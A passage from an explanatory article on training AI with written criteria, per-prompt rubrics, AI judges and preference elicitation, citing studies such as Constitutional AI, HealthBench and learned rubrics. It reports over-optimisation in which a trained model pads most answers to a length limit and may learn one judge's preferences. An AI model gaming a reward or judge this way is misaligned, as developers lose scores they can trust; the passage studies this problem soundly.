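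For a story about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model favoured a first-person account without any dialogue. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to reward escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model rewarded rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. A developer who optimised for the criteria might therefore get eventful stories that are not very distinctive.

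This is weaker evidence than the comparison with people's choices, because nobody judged the generated texts and the researchers only checked the two predictors against each other. They also did not train a language model on either set of scores. Since the qualities that the full model scored highly all have names, some of the difficulty may be getting a judge to recognise them.

### The case for written criteria

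Written criteria have practical advantages even when they are incomplete. A developer who notices that a list rewards too much dialogue can delete that item and rescore the same stories, whereas changing a reward model usually means collecting new labels and retraining it. Users and outside experts can read the list and object to it. A language model can apply the list to millions of outputs at little cost.

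Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early method that used written criteria. A model criticised and revised its own answers using a short list of principles. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still judged which answers were more helpful. DeepMind had also written rules for its chatbot Sparrow, but it paid people to decide whether Sparrow had broken them.

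Newer methods use a separate rubric for each prompt, so the criteria can be much more specific. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, works this way, using criteria that doctors wrote. In a training method called rubrics as rewards, a language model scores each answer against such a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains the answering model to score higher.

The score still depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions five times, using the same rubrics but a different judge each time. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst results (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039). On a test of science questions, the trained models scored between 0.345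 and 0.406.

Rubrics did not prevent over-optimisation either. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. The problem was fairly easy to correct, at least with another judge, where a length penalty cut the share of answers at the limit from 42.9% to 0.2% and the score rose slightly.

Using several judges might seem an obvious remedy for their differences, but the average of two judges produced a model that scored 0.307, between the results of using each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). Liu and colleagues got better results by ignoring answers on which the judges disagreed strongly and giving more weight to the more confident judge. They measured confidence from the probabilities that a judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5:

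confidence = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, while another is evenly split between 1 and 5. The first judge's rating has a variance of 0 and a confidence of 1. The second judge's rating averages 3, with a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2. The weighted rating is (1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or about 3.8, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

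The best combination scored 0.364 on HealthBench, 0.025 above the best single judge. However, the model that marked the HealthBench answers was also one of the two training judges, so the trained model may have learned to match that judge's preferences as well as to give better medical answers. On the science test, which has known answers, the improvement was only 0.006.

People also differ when they apply written rules. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors using the same code disagreed 60% of the time about identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work made the inspectors more consistent, but additional rules did not.

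### Learning the criteria from preferences

Developers can also use human comparisons to work out what the criteria should be. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. The researchers recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree and collected 5,651 comparisons between two reports on the same question. At least three experts judged each pair.

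The researchers then trained a language model to write a rubric for each question, with a weight for every criterion. Another model scored both reports against the rubric. Suppose the rubric gives "covers the relevant laws" a weight of 3 and "is clearly organised" a weight of 1. If one report scores 0.8 and 0.4 on these criteria, its total is (3 × 0.8 + 0.4)/4, or 0.70. If the other scores 0.6 and 0.9, its total is 0.675. The rubric-writing model earned a point if the report that most experts preferred had the higher total and lost a point if it did not. It also earned a smaller reward when an AI judge rated the rubric relevant and complete.

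| Method | Matched the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| General rubrics written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 choosing between reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics learned from comparisons | 65.7% |

General rubrics did no better than guessing, perhaps because the researchers had discarded weak reports and kept only pairs that were hard to tell apart. Learned rubrics did best, although each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

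Lv and colleagues say the learned rubrics came close to a practical limit of 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed. But they scored the rubrics against the majority of at least three experts, which is often easier to predict than one expert's choice. With three experts, 71.4% would be the limit only if opinion was evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest. If every expert instead had an 83% chance of choosing the better report, two experts would still agree about 71% of the time, but a perfect predictor would match the majority 92% of the time. The rubrics may therefore be much further from the limit than the researchers suggest.

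The researchers did not report training an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons. Such a model's accuracy would have shown how much information, if any, was lost by writing the preferences down as criteria.

The researchers used the rubrics to train a system that writes reports. It scored 49.3 out of 100 on a public test, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics and 42.9 with general rubrics. Language models marked these reports, so it is unclear whether the experts would have noticed a similar improvement. The researchers also did not check every criterion the model wrote. Developers who value criteria because people can inspect them would still need someone to inspect these.

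### Asking people what they want

A model can also interview people about their preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4, now long superseded, question people for up to five minutes and then predict their decisions. These decisions were about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The researchers recruited 388 participants and assigned 20 to 30 to each combination of method and subject.

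GPT-4 interviewed some participants about their preferences, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about specific cases it had made up. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences. The interviews produced better predictions than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every topic, though the difference for moral questions could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

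Descriptions of acceptable email addresses were slightly worse than no information. The difference may have been due to chance, but some participants also contradicted what they had written. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted a .edu address. The participant had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule.

Questions can also shape the preferences they are meant to reveal, particularly if people form their views while answering. Li and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing the final decisions of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a description. The two groups answered similarly, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

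Made-up cases are especially useful for finding exceptions. If the model had shown the participant a university address during the interview, they could have changed the rule before anyone relied on it.
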